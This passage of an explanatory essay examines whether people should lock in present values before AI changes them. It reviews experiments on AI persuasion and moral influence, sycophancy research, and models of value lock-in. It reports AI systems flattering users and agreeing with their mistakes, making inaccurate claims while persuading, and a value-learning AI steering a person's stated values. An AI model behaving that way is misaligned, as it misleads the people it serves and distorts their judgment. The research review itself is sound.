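A 20-year wait is as good as committing now when the yearly risk is about 2.2%. Shorter waits can still be better than committing now at slightly higher risks, but above about 2.8% no wait is worthwhile. If corruption is milder, so that *c* is 0.7, these thresholds rise to about 4.1% and 6.4%. Two people who agree on how likely corruption is may therefore disagree about committing if one of them thinks corruption would be much worse.

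Nobody has measured any of these quantities, and the results depend on the model's simplifications. At a yearly risk of 1%, the optimal wait is about 64 years, by which time the chance of corruption has reached 48%. Waiting that long is worth the risk in the model because the model assumes that moral learning continues at the same pace indefinitely. For anyone who expects learning to slow down, the best time to commit is earlier.

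The model also keeps the yearly risk constant, whereas in the closing-window argument the risk rises. If the risk is 0.5% for ten years and then jumps to 10%, waiting ten years is worth about 1.16 and waiting twenty only about 0.66, so the best time to commit is just before the jump. But people would have to predict when the jump will come, and under the third premise they may not realise it if they wait too long.

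The model's most important omission is the possibility that present values may be wrong, or that people may specify them wrongly. In the model, present values can be improved, but committing to them is still worth 1 for certain. Suppose instead that committing today has a one-in-five chance of preserving a terrible mistake, with an outcome worth 0.3, and that twenty years' work would remove this danger. Committing now is then worth 0.86, and a 20-year wait breaks even at a yearly risk of about 3.3% instead of 2.2%.

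Dearnaley's attempts to specify which values an AI system should follow show how easily this could go wrong. One option is the values people would have if AI were not affecting them. He thinks these are practically impossible to work out, because AI will have affected almost everything about their society. Another is the values people held just before superintelligent AI arrived. There would be plenty of records of these, but people at that time would have had little experience of uploaded minds or genetic redesign, so their views on these would be naive. An early commitment made then would therefore have little guidance for the situations it was supposed to govern.

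The philosopher William MacAskill rejects the fifth premise because he thinks present values need a great deal of improvement. The economist Robin Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) quotes him as calling for "as much moral progress as possible before any point of lock-in". MacAskill's ideal is a "long reflection", in which people who are safe from calamity debate what a flourishing society would be. He thinks it would be worth spending many centuries on this before doing anything irreversible. In the model, safety from calamity would have to include a very low yearly risk of corruption. So his proposal is a good reason to wait if people can first make themselves safe from manipulation, but supporters of early commitment doubt that they can.

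People might also be able to lower the risk by slowing AI development, an option the model omits. Dearnaley compares building superintelligent AI in 10 years, with a 10% risk of human extinction, and in 110 years, with a 5% risk. If civilization then spreads through the galaxy for a million years, he calculates that the century's delay loses about 0.03% of the total value, while the better odds of survival add more than 5%. His example is about extinction, but the same reasoning applies to permanent corruption and favours delaying AI over committing to values in a hurry. He concedes that a century-long pause would be very hard to coordinate.

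### Why Dai and Dearnaley also fear lock-in

Dai accepts much of the case for alarm, but he thinks committing to values early could also be disastrous. In an exchange with Christiano, he listed ways the world could go permanently wrong. In one, AI-powered persuasion destroys most people's ability to reason their way towards philosophical truth. In another, people try to protect themselves from a volatile world by locking in what they currently think their values are, perhaps by writing them into AI systems as goals or asking their AI systems to guard them against value drift. Dai considers this a failure because people cannot reliably tell drift from philosophical progress, so measures to prevent drift would block progress too. For example, if Anna has never thought about whether shrimp can suffer, an assistant told to preserve her values might keep her from hearing an argument that would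 have persuaded her to care.

He also described how a defence against manipulation could lock values in without anyone deciding to do so. Suppose Christiano's AI system predicts what an uncorrupted Dai would say and treats anything unusual as a sign of manipulation. If Dai changes his mind for good reasons, his own AI system may warn him that Christiano's will flag him as manipulated if he says so. Moral progress would then depend on what these filters let through. If the early filters were bad, people could not easily work together to improve them, because any suggested improvement might be part of an attack.

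Christiano preferred to have AI systems judge a message by its likely effects on the reader rather than by whether the sender was compromised. He also hoped people would postpone most moral deliberation until rapid technological change was over. Postponing it would protect present values for a while without binding anyone to them afterwards. He was unsure whether people would stop arguing on the internet in the meantime, and whether communities could later recover their trust in one another.

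Dearnaley fears lock-in and unguided change about equally. He assumes that a superintelligent AI system pursues whatever humans want, and points out that it will also influence what they want. He compares this to mounting a weather-vane on the front of a self-driving car and programming the car to drive wherever the vane points. The car's own movement would affect the vane, and nobody could predict where the car would end up.

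One way to make the car's course predictable is to fix the vane in place, which corresponds to locking in the values of the early twenty-first century. Dearnaley thinks this is clearly a bad idea, because those values already lag behind the circumstances of their own time and would break down sooner or later as technology changed.

Dearnaley's fear of drift comes from the mathematics of random walks. Someone who steps left or right at random along an endless street will keep returning to her starting point, but if she can step in thousands of independent directions, she will almost certainly wander off and never return. Human values can vary in a great many ways, and Dearnaley thinks that shared genes currently pull them back when culture carries them too far. Gene editing could remove that pull. He put the chance that human values would change beyond recognition at roughly 50%, and he noted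 that drift may itself end in the lock-in of whatever values people have reached by then.

He would like values to change only for reasons that earlier people would endorse on reflection. One approach is to give AI systems a goal that penalizes distance from the values people held just before superintelligence, which would slow change without forbidding it. He worried that even this was presumptuous, since it would give one generation's prejudices permanent influence. His position is hard to combine with the closing-window argument. He shares the fear behind it, that people will approve of changes their predecessors would have hated, but he expects a full commitment to present values to fail as well.

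### Manipulating the commitment

A planned commitment gives manipulators a date to aim for. While values remain open to change, a group that manipulates the public has to keep doing so, because its rivals can undo its work. If a commitment will be permanent, the group only has to succeed once. Suppose a government announces that in 2030 it will write its citizens' values into the AI systems that run the country. The beef producers' association then has a strong reason to spend its whole budget in 2029. The risk of corruption would therefore rise just before the commitment meant to prevent it.

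The AI system learning the values could also be the manipulator. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) points out that an agent learning new values already has some, and these can affect how willing it is to learn and how likely it is to manipulate the process. For example, an assistant that already favours economic growth might help Anna write down her values by asking questions that lead her towards growth. Armstrong reports a full solution for agents that assign probabilities to the goals they might have, but acknowledges that this type of agent may be too restrictive. His solution would not stop a person from using an obedient AI system to influence what Anna writes.

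Manipulators can exploit the fear of manipulation. The leader of a movement could tell his followers that AI has corrupted everyone outside the movement, that their own doubts are symptoms of corruption, and that they should let the movement's AI system protect their beliefs. The closing-window argument's third premise, that corrupted people do not notice their corruption, makes him hard to refute because it lets him dismiss anyone who sincerely denies being corrupt. To avoid arguing in the same way, a supporter of early commitment needs independent evidence of manipulation, such as records of what a system was designed to do.

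Dai expects some groups to do this to themselves without a scheming leader. People gain status by showing loyalty to a cause, so a few members might ask their AI systems to make their faith unshakable, and others might copy them so as not to fall behind. The sceptic who debated him agreed that people would use AI to compete for status, but doubted that many would lock in their values, because the ways to earn status change over time and someone who could no longer change her mind would probably lose out later.

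Timing is another problem for the fourth premise. Commitments available before AGI depend on human judges, officials and developers, whose values AI systems may be able to change. A commitment that does not depend on them requires AGI that reliably does what its designers intend, and Forethought says the right stabilizing features might take additional time to develop after AGI arrives. Persuasive AI could arrive before either of these, so people may no longer have the values they wanted to protect by the time they can make a lasting commitment.

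The same technology might serve both purposes. Kokotajlo imagines people who, as a joke, program a persuasion tool to make its audience want as many paperclips as possible, and then try it on themselves. It works, so they keep using it to make sure they never stop wanting them. He considers the story very unrealistic, but expects some people to use such tools to become more committed to the ideology they already hold, which would feel to them like protecting their values.

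Supporters can reply that a commitment need not be perfect at the start, since it could provide a few decades of stability first and more later. Forethought also suggests that AI well below human level in some areas might be enough for extreme stability. A temporary commitment might protect present values until better tools exist. But people would then have to decide whether to extend it, after AI systems had been influencing them for decades.

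## What experiments show about AI changing opinions and values

The closing-window argument assumes that AI systems will strongly influence what people value. Most large experiments on AI persuasion have measured something other than values. The results can be sorted by four outcomes. An AI system might change Anna's factual belief that the restaurant's farm treats its cattle well. It might change her attitude on an issue, such as whether the government should tax beef. It might change her moral judgment of a case, such as whether a farmer did wrong by leaving a sick cow untreated overnight. Or it might change a lasting value, such as her concern that animals should not suffer.

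The first three can change while the value stays the same. Bad news about the farm, for example, changed Anna's order but not her concern for cattle. To show that her value had changed, a researcher would need evidence that she gave animal suffering less weight across many choices, including some the chatbot never mentioned, and still did so long after the conversation.

### Factual beliefs and political attitudes

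Chatbots can make people's factual beliefs more or less accurate. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which AI systems talked people out of conspiracy theories and others in which they talked people into them.

Researchers have studied political attitudes more thoroughly. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments in which 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models, which had instructions to argue for a fixed position on one of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, the average version of the AI moved people 9.4 points towards its position. The researchers estimated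 that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, and those who had initially disagreed 26.5 points. Talking with GPT-4o moved people 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written.

The 2026 experiments compared AI systems with human persuaders, who messaged strangers about ten British policy questions. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the questions, and the researchers paid for about eight hours of preparation and offered prizes of up to £1,000. Some debaters tried again after practising against the AI that had beaten them and studying what it would have written in their place.

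| Human persuaders | Their effect on attitudes (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among people who at first opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with an AI system, compared with 24–34% after talking with a human. In a further experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked with an AI system gave about 21 pence more than a control group, and those who had talked with a professional canvasser gave about 7 pence more. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports sizable effects on behaviour, including signing real petitions, in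 two studies with 14,779 British adults.

Hause Lin, Gabriela Czarnek and colleagues tested whether AI can change candidate preferences, which might be harder to shift than other opinions because many voters have already made up their minds. They randomly assigned people to talk with an AI model that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American election or the 2025 Canadian or Polish election. *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* reports larger shifts in preference than researchers typically find from video advertisements. But participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia cautions that the effects might not carry over to real campaigns.

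People can also pick up an opinion from software that is not openly arguing for it. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to favour one answer. The assistant influenced both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

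In two experiments with 2,582 people, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) also found that biased suggestions shifted attitudes (*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*). Most participants did not notice the bias. The questions included the death penalty and whether people convicted of serious crimes should be allowed to vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that the shift was about half a point on a five-point scale and that warnings about possible bias did little to reduce it. Both teams measured attitudes after a single writing task. A view on the death penalty is closer to a value than a view on rail fares, but a half-point shift could still reflect a new belief about whether executions deter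 murder, for example, rather than a change in values.

### What makes AI persuasive

The simplest explanation for the results of the political experiments is that AI systems persuade people by making many factual claims quickly. Hackenburg and colleagues tested eight persuasive strategies in their 2025 experiments. Telling the AI to supply facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points.

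The 2026 team tested this explanation by holding the AI to roughly human length and speed. Without those limits, it answered almost instantly with 294 words, while an elite debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. With them, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The restriction changed several things at once, so the result doesn't prove that the drop in claims alone eliminated the lead. But participants' ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were fell about twice as far as their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation.

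Training can also make models more persuasive. The 2025 team trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each possible reply would change a person's opinion. At every turn, the persuader wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This is the attacker's advantage that Dai described, because the system learns from a measure of its own success. The method added 2.3 points for openly available models but only about 0.6 for the leading commercial ones. It made a small model that is cheap to run at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o, so a group like the beef producers' association would not need a large budget.

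Personalization had less effect than many people had feared. Giving the AI information about a participant, such as her age, politics and reasons for her initial view, added about 0.4 points on average. An assistant that had talked with Anna every day for years would know far more about her, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of long acquaintance.

More persuasive AI tended to be less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of the claims in the 2025 experiments as accurate. But when one version of GPT-4o was told to supply information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive set-ups, about 30% of claims were inaccurate. The falsehoods were probably a by-product of making so many claims, since telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. Participants were poor judges of accuracy.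 In the 2026 study, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that it had lied or made things up.

The strategies that failed are as relevant to the closing-window argument as the one that worked. Moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own moral values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the listener's experiences, both did worse than the plain instruction to persuade. If AI moves attitudes mostly by supplying facts, real or invented, then people in these experiments were probably, in large part, applying their existing values to new beliefs. That can do great harm when the beliefs are false, but correcting the beliefs could undo it.

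### Moral judgments

Experiments on moral judgment come closer to testing values. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), participants read advice from ChatGPT and then considered whether to sacrifice one person to save five. The advice influenced their answers whether or not it came with an argument. New facts can explain political persuasion, but they can't explain why people followed advice that gave no reasons. Those people may have been unsure and glad to be given an answer.

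*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether conversation with a chatbot could change people's general moral outlook. The researchers built one chatbot that argued from deontology, which judges acts by moral rules, and another that argued from utilitarianism, which judges acts by their effect on overall well-being. In the first experiment, 124 people answered 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots and answered again. Two weeks after that, they answered alone again.

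A single count of who accepts a harmful act cannot separate the two outlooks, because someone might accept it out of concern for the greater good or out of indifference to the rule against it. Lyu and colleagues therefore used a method called process dissociation. In its standard form, *p* is the share of cases in which a person rejects a harm that does no net good, and *q* is the share in which she rejects a harm that does more good than bad. Then:

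Utilitarian score: U = p − q

Deontological score: D = q / (1 − U)

Suppose Anna rejects 90% of the pointless harms and 50% of the beneficial ones. Her utilitarian score is 0.4 and her deontological score is about 0.83. If a chatbot persuades her to reject only 30% of the beneficial harms, her utilitarian score rises to 0.6, while her deontological score falls only to 0.75. Under this method, most of the change counts as greater concern for consequences.

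Each chatbot strengthened the outlook it argued for and left the other roughly unchanged. Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations on deontological scores and 0.98 on utilitarian scores, which are large by the usual standards of psychology. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. In a second experiment, the shifts extended to how people evaluated social and political policies.

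Lyu and colleagues take the persistence as a sign that participants had internalized the principles. This is some of the best evidence that AI can change more than an opinion on one issue. But in the first experiment, participants answered the same 20 dilemmas they had discussed with the chatbot, so some may have remembered their earlier conclusions. Two weeks is also a short time for testing whether a change in values lasts.

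In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied a smaller sample of 53 people in Hong Kong. Participants used a nine-point scale to rate the immorality of short scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They then discussed four scenarios with a chatbot that tried to change their ratings and four with one that avoided moral topics. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if someone had rated a scenario above five and for strictness if they had rated it below five.

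Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, average ratings in the lenient condition fell from 7.5 before the conversation to 7.0 just after it and 6.8 at the follow-up. In the strict condition, which included only 26 people, they rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7. Ratings of the other scenarios barely changed. The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, so some of the change might have come from extreme first ratings drifting back by chance, though Teng and colleagues report that further analysis ruled this out.

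They also conclude that participants were unaware of the manipulation, because people found both chatbots equally likable and convincing. That is weak evidence, since someone can notice that a chatbot is arguing with her and still like it. The experiment also measured judgments of particular cases, not moral values as the title suggests. A participant who becomes more lenient towards the manager may still value fairness just as much but have thought of an excuse for him. A change in values might also have affected participants' views on how severely to punish wrongdoers, but those views showed no consistent shift.

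### Value judgments in real conversations

Experimenters tell their chatbots to persuade, but most people who use an assistant ask it for help. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that ordinary conversations might be undermining users' judgment. They studied about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude models from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic when they wrote the paper. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on several scales. The stronger model's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time.

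One scale measured "value judgment distortion potential", meaning how far a user defers to the AI on moral judgments or on what her own values are. Suppose Anna asks whether she is wrong to refuse her father's Sunday roast. If the assistant helped her work out how much the meal and her principles each matter to her, the conversation would score "none". It would score "moderate" if the assistant regularly told her who was right and she accepted its verdicts, and "severe" if she trusted nobody else's ethical guidance. Anthropic reports rates of roughly 1 conversation in 70 for mild cases, 1 in 210 for moderate and 1 in 2,100 for severe. At 100 million conversations a day, the severe rate would mean almost 48,000 cases daily.

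These rates measure the potential for distortion, not how often anyone's values changed. Sharma and colleagues compare this potential to a patient's reliance on a doctor, which is harmful only if the doctor's decisions depart from what the patient cares about. They also looked for actual harm, using clues such as expressions of regret. In the main sample, they found people who had adopted false beliefs (0.048% of conversations) and people who had acted against their values (0.018%), but nobody whose value judgments had been distorted.

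The method could easily miss such people. It examined each conversation separately, so it could not follow someone over months, and it relied on users recognising the harm and mentioning it. People with corrupted values would do neither if the closing-window argument's third premise is true. Not finding them is therefore weak evidence against their existence, though it gives no reason to believe they exist.

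The conversations also differ from the contest between attacker and defender that Dai described. In the moderate and severe cases, users nearly always asked for the verdicts, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and rarely pushed back. The assistant most often judged someone's character, for example by calling a partner toxic, or told the user what to do. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got more approval than average, but those in which value judgments appeared to have been distorted got less. The share of conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, including distortion of beliefs and actions, rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether this reflected changes in the models, the users, or who chose to leave ratings.

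### Decay, attention and true claims

Most of the measured effect on attitudes fades. In the 2025 experiments, 36–42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month. A researcher's summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* gives a similar figure, about a third after more than a month. The 2026 team questioned 2,782 participants again after five to ten months. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared when the team gave people another chance to donate about four and a half months later.

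But people talk with assistants repeatedly. Suppose that Anna has a conversation each month that moves her attitude 10 points, and that 40% of any accumulated shift survives to the next month. The shift after each conversation would be 10 points, then 14, then 15.6, and would level off at 10 / (1 − 0.4), or about 16.7. It would fade if the conversations stopped, unless something else, such as new friends or habits, reinforced the attitude. The calculation assumes that every conversation works as well as the first, which is doubtful once Anna has heard the arguments.

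People also choose what they pay attention to. Researchers paid the participants in the 2026 political experiments, who spent a median of 14 minutes in conversation. Both Hackenburg teams doubt that many people would sit through long, fact-filled political arguments unless they were paid. This limits what a campaign can do with a chatbot that strangers have no reason to talk to. People's choice of what to pay attention to protects them less from an assistant they already consult about their relationships and health, or from one that completes their sentences.

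Lasting values may also be harder to change than attitudes. Teng and colleagues describe moral beliefs as deeply ingrained and stable over time, and the ratings in their control condition were consistent with this, though only over two weeks. Surveys of the same people over many years are a better test, but stability in surveys from before chatbots became common would show only that values withstood older influences. Christiano worried that values might stay stable under familiar kinds of change but not under new ones.

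Finally, much of the measured persuasion may have done people good. If a chatbot accurately tells Anna that a farm is cruel and she changes her mind about buying from it, the chatbot hasn't corrupted her. Most of the claims in the 2025 experiments were accurate, and AI may leave voters better informed than the advertising it displaces. But true claims can still mislead if a persuader picks only those that favour one side, and these systems' task was to win people over to a fixed position.

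### How far the first premise is supported

Experiments provide strong evidence that AI systems can shift political attitudes more than skilled people can in a short written conversation. This is a narrower claim than the first premise. There is moderate evidence, from much smaller samples, that AI can shift moral judgments for at least two weeks. None of the experiments described here shows that AI has changed what someone cares about for its own sake, which is the kind of change that would matter for Anna and the cattle.

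The premise is a forecast, so the effects measured today do not settle it. The 2025 team estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add about 1.6 points of persuasion. They found a larger difference of 3.5 points between two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training. AI systems therefore seem likely to become more persuasive, but getting steadily better at shifting attitudes would not necessarily enable them to change values. Their influence on a whole society also depends on whether they push in the same direction, as they would if the few assistants that most people use shared a moral outlook. Chatbots arguing for rival candidates would partly cancel each other out.

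Researchers could test the first premise directly by randomly assigning people to use assistants with different moral leanings for a year, then stop. A year later, they could measure what participants would give up for animals, strangers or tradition, using real money and choices the assistants had never discussed. They could also check whether any difference between the groups remained after correcting false beliefs. If it did, the premise would have the evidence it now lacks, although researchers would still have to ask whether participants had reason to regret the change.

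## Flattering AI and the hardening of existing values

In the persuasion experiments, researchers told AI systems to change people's minds. In ordinary use, an assistant is more likely to tell people they are already right. Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. If sycophancy is widespread, AI may mainly harden the values people already hold, and those who rush to protect their values from change may be guarding against the wrong danger.

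Agreement isn't always sycophantic. If Anna says that cattle feel pain, an assistant should agree with her. An assistant can also flatter her while contradicting her. For example, if she admits she was wrong to shout at her father, it might reply that she did what was right for her. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) call this social sycophancy, because the reply affirms her and her actions even though it rejects her claim.

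### How models learn to agree

Developers usually train an assistant in three stages. The model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, then to imitate example answers. Finally, people compare pairs of answers, and developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind people prefer. Suppose Anna asks whether her father was unfair to complain about her lentils. One answer says he was, and another points out that he had spent all morning cooking. If raters like Anna choose the first kind even slightly more often, the assistant will learn to take the user's side.

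*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) reports that five AI assistants were consistently sycophantic. Agreement with the user's views was also one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), one reason OpenAI gave was that training had put too much weight on users' immediate "thumbs up" clicks.

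Later work suggests that approval is not the only cause, and perhaps not the main one. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three tests of sycophancy on three small open models at each stage of training. Before any training on preferences, the models were about as sycophantic, on average, as the finished models. Training on preferences raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. In one test, a user describes her background and beliefs, then asks which of two opinions the model supports. The finished models chose the user's opinion 92–94% of the time. Models that had only learned to continue text chose it about 72% of the time, perhaps because what follows an opinion in ordinary writing usually fits it. But OpenAI blamed clicks from its own users, which Yang and colleagues did not study, so both explanations may be right.

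Raters' preference for agreement also varies. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large collections of human judgments. Raters chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate. The most important exception for values was mistaken claims about morality and relationships. In one collection, raters favoured the more agreeable answer to these claims by 23.4 points, while in another they slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

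Flattery can also arise when developers have an AI model grade the answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a Claude model to write grading rules for admirable values such as supportiveness. The rules for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each of 20 values, the researchers trained one small model under rules that promoted the value and another under rules that promoted its opposite. The models trained to promote the values wrongly agreed with users 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained to promote the opposites. The effect is small, and the researchers had picked values likely to show it. Even so, it suggests that naming good values may not be enough to commit an AI system to them, because the system learns from someone's interpretation of the name.

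### How often current models flatter

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on 3,027 requests for personal advice. They report that the models endorsed what the user had done or planned 48% more than people did. The Decoder reads the differences in their chart as percentage points above the human rate of 39%, which would put the models' rate at about 87%. The calculation counts only answers that endorsed or rejected the action, and the typical model gave such answers to only about 885 of the requests. The models also sided with the poster in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where the site's users had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

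Newer models differ widely in how often they flatter users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages designed to invite flattery and sent them to 14 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The share of replies that agreed when they should have objected ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across the models. These messages were unusually likely to draw flattery, so the figures do not show how often it occurs in everyday use. But the range suggests that developers can remove most of the tendency, at least as this test measures it.

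The models wrongly agreed 34.2% of the time on average when a message signalled that its writer was closed to other views, compared with 14.0% when the writer seemed open. Flattery may therefore do most to harden the convictions that were already least likely to change.

Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before her message raised wrongful agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Using somebody else's profile made little difference. The profiles were artificial, but many real assistants store similar notes. An assistant with notes about Anna's diet may be more likely to agree with her about farming than one with no notes about her.

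### What agreeable AI does to its users

In the most realistic of their three experiments, Cheng and colleagues asked 800 people to recall a real conflict and discuss it with an AI model for eight turns. The model either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. On seven-point scales, people whose actions it endorsed rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The effects were larger in two experiments in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in someone else's conflict. In messages to the other person, 50% of participants whose actions the model had endorsed apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

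Participants also rated the flattering replies as better and were about 13% more inclined to return to the flattering model. The study's evidence for dependence is this intention to return, measured after a single session. Telling people that a reply came from an AI system made them trust it less but did not reduce its influence.

Because the comparison group heard disapproval, the results don't separate the effect of flattery from the effect of criticism. Cheng and colleagues considered neutral replies, but found that people often took them for approval. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) used a neutral AI in an experiment with 1,099 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. After one conversation about a conflict, users of the sycophantic version were no more likely than users of the neutral one to blame the other person, and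 no worse at seeing that person's side. Some of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore have come from the critical AI.

Experiments on political attitudes had a cleaner comparison. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 Americans. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first, in which 1,083 people talked with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a version instructed to validate their views, another with a version that questioned them, and a third with the default version. A control group talked about cats and dogs.

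*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the validating version of the chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and people 4.04 points more certain of them. The questioning version made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. GPT-4o without special instructions had no significant effect on extremity, so the results show that a flattering chatbot can make attitudes more extreme, but not that most chatbots were doing so.

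A later experiment tested validation and information separately. Chatbots hardened attitudes mainly by supplying facts that favoured one side, while validation explained why people enjoyed the conversation. This fits the persuasion results, in which factual claims also produced most of the persuasion. People considered the sycophantic chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased, which makes it difficult for them to notice their own attitudes hardening. The conversations also led people to rate themselves further above average in traits such as intelligence and empathy.

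The best evidence so far does not show that longer use compounds these effects. Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, most of whom discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI. Compared with the neutral version, the sycophantic one did not make people significantly more certain, less humble about their opinions or more inclined to think themselves better than average.

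The sycophantic AI did affect how users felt about other people. They rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They also became nearly as inclined to seek advice from the AI as from friends and family. In a separate experiment, 54.6% of 500 people who tried all three versions chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Flattery might harden values indirectly. If a user stops taking her doubts to her father because it takes less effort to make the assistant understand her, she loses someone who would have argued with her. This is conjecture, however, because the participants spent no less time with others.

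### How agreement turns into false certainty

A simple calculation shows how much damage an assistant could do merely by agreeing. Suppose Anna is 60% sure that it is wrong for anyone to eat beef. A moral realist can read this as her estimate that the claim is true, and an anti-realist as her estimate that she would accept it after careful reflection. She asks her assistant, and it agrees. The odds that she is right should then change as follows:

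new odds = old odds × (chance it agrees if she is right ÷ chance it agrees if she is wrong)

Anna starts with odds of 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5, that she is right. An honest adviser might agree with her 90% of the time when she is right and 30% of the time when she is wrong, so each agreement would triple her odds. If she treats the assistant like that adviser, one agreement raises her odds to 4.5, a second to 13.5 and a third to 40.5. But if the assistant would have agreed whatever she said, its agreement is not evidence that she is right, and her odds should stay at 1.5. The table also includes a mildly informative assistant, which agrees 90% of the time when she is right and 80% when she is wrong.

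| Number of agreements | Anna's confidence, counting each at 3 to 1 | Justified if the assistant always agrees | Justified if it agrees 90% or 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 82% | 60% | 63% |
| 2 | 93% | 60% | 65% |
| 3 | 98% | 60% | 68% |

After an assistant that always agrees has agreed with Anna three times, she is almost certain, though she has learned nothing. Even with an honest assistant, asking again provides less evidence than it seems to, because three answers from one source are not three independent opinions.

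Anna could check by asking the opposite question. In an example from *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), someone who asks a chatbot whether films are getting longer is likely to hear agreement, and so is someone who asks whether they are getting shorter. UNU's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a model in which even a perfectly rational user of a sycophantic AI can spiral into false confidence. Applying the formula correctly does not help Anna unless she also knows how often the assistant agrees with people who are wrong.

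### The lock-in hypothesis

The same mistake could spread through a whole society. Models learn from what people write and prefer, repeat it to them, and then learn from people whom earlier models have influenced. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) proposes that this loop entrenches beliefs and values until the alternatives dwindle or disappear. This kind of lock-in could happen without anyone deciding to commit to anything, unlike the kind Forethought described, which a ruling power sets up on purpose.

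In their formal model, a group of people and one AI system try to estimate an unknown number. At each step, every person takes a new measurement, with some random error, and reports her overall estimate to the system. The system combines the reports and announces a result, which each person combines with her own measurements. She treats the announcement as independent evidence, although it already contains her earlier estimate, so she counts her own opinion twice. Her next report passes the double-counted opinion back to the system, and the cycle repeats.

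Let *N* be the number of participants including the AI system, λ₁ the weight it gives to each person's estimate, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to its announcement. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group is certain to miss the truth if:

(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂ > 1

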